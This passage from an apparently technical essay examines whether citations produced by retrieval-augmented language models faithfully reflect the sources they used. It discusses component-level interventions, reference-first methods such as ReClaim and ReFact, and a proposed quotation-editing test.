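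Many components contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any single one typically recovered only 10–30%. An early step seemed to detect that the document and the question named the same thing. Although the question was identical in both runs, changing the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences.

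The researchers could also change the citations directly. Increasing the output of the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Reducing the output of another group by 40% removed 9 of 13 unnecessary citations but slightly reduced accuracy.

These results suggest that whether a model cites a document can depend partly on matching names, in a process somewhat separate from producing the answer. But the irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so checking for the word "Uganda" was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

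The separation may not be complete either. On HotpotQA, which requires several documents, the 20% increase raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. It also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so some of the same components may help produce the answer. van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell whether "Kampala" came from the document or from memory. The study also covers only one small model that writes the claim first.

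### What order and hidden passages can guarantee

When the reference comes first, it is in the model's context and can influence the claim, but it won't necessarily do so. Wallat and colleagues note that models vary in how much they rely on their own written reasoning, and sometimes reach an answer that doesn't depend on it. In the same way, a model could write a claim that doesn't depend on the quotation before it.

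Command R+ is some evidence that choosing sources early isn't enough. Its standard procedure selects the documents to cite, writes an answer and then adds the citations, yet a few copied words could still change the citations. ReFact, which quotes before it draws a conclusion, still gave the original answer to 12–18% of questions when Jin and colleagues altered the facts in its passages.

The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2025) ranks methods by how likely they are to produce unfaithful citations. It puts post-hoc citation at the unfaithful end and citing during writing closer to the faithful end. This ranking is based on how the methods work, since the experiment tested only one model. A post-hoc citation can happen to identify the document the model used, but the method doesn't ensure it.

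A reference-first system allows a simpler test. After the model quotes passage A, the program could change 1932 to 1934 in the quotation and let the model continue. If the claim gives 1934, it depends on the quotation, but if it gives 1932, the model took the date from the original passage or from memory. Repeating the test with the passages hidden would show how much hiding them increases the claim's dependence on the quotation. None of the main studies of FRONT, Attribute First or ReClaim reports such a test.

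Hiding the passages from the claim writer doesn't guarantee that a claim depends on its reference either, since the writer can still use its memory and the earlier references. Xia and colleagues are inconsistent about whether ReClaim's claim writer receives the question. Their formula and a training example leave it out, but a diagram of the system includes it. If the writer does receive the question, it can more easily answer from memory.

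ReClaim's results with poorer passages are indirect evidence that its answers depend on the sources. On ELI5, ReClaim's two-model version had a correctness score of 17.8 with selected passages, close to the 16.8 that Llama 3 8B scored from memory. Those two scores are consistent with ReClaim answering largely from memory. With unselected search results, however, ReClaim's score fell to 6.5. If it had mostly been using memory and adding matching references, worse passages should not have lowered its score so far below what the same model achieved without any passages.

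This comparison isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may have made the model less able to answer from memory, and an average doesn't describe individual claims. The comparison also can't separate the effect of hiding the passages from the effects of writing order and close copying.

Even if every claim depended on its reference, memory could still influence the choice of reference. If one passage gave 1930 as the opening date and another gave 1932, a model that remembered 1932 might quote only the second. The claim would pass the editing test, but the reader wouldn't learn that the sources disagreed.
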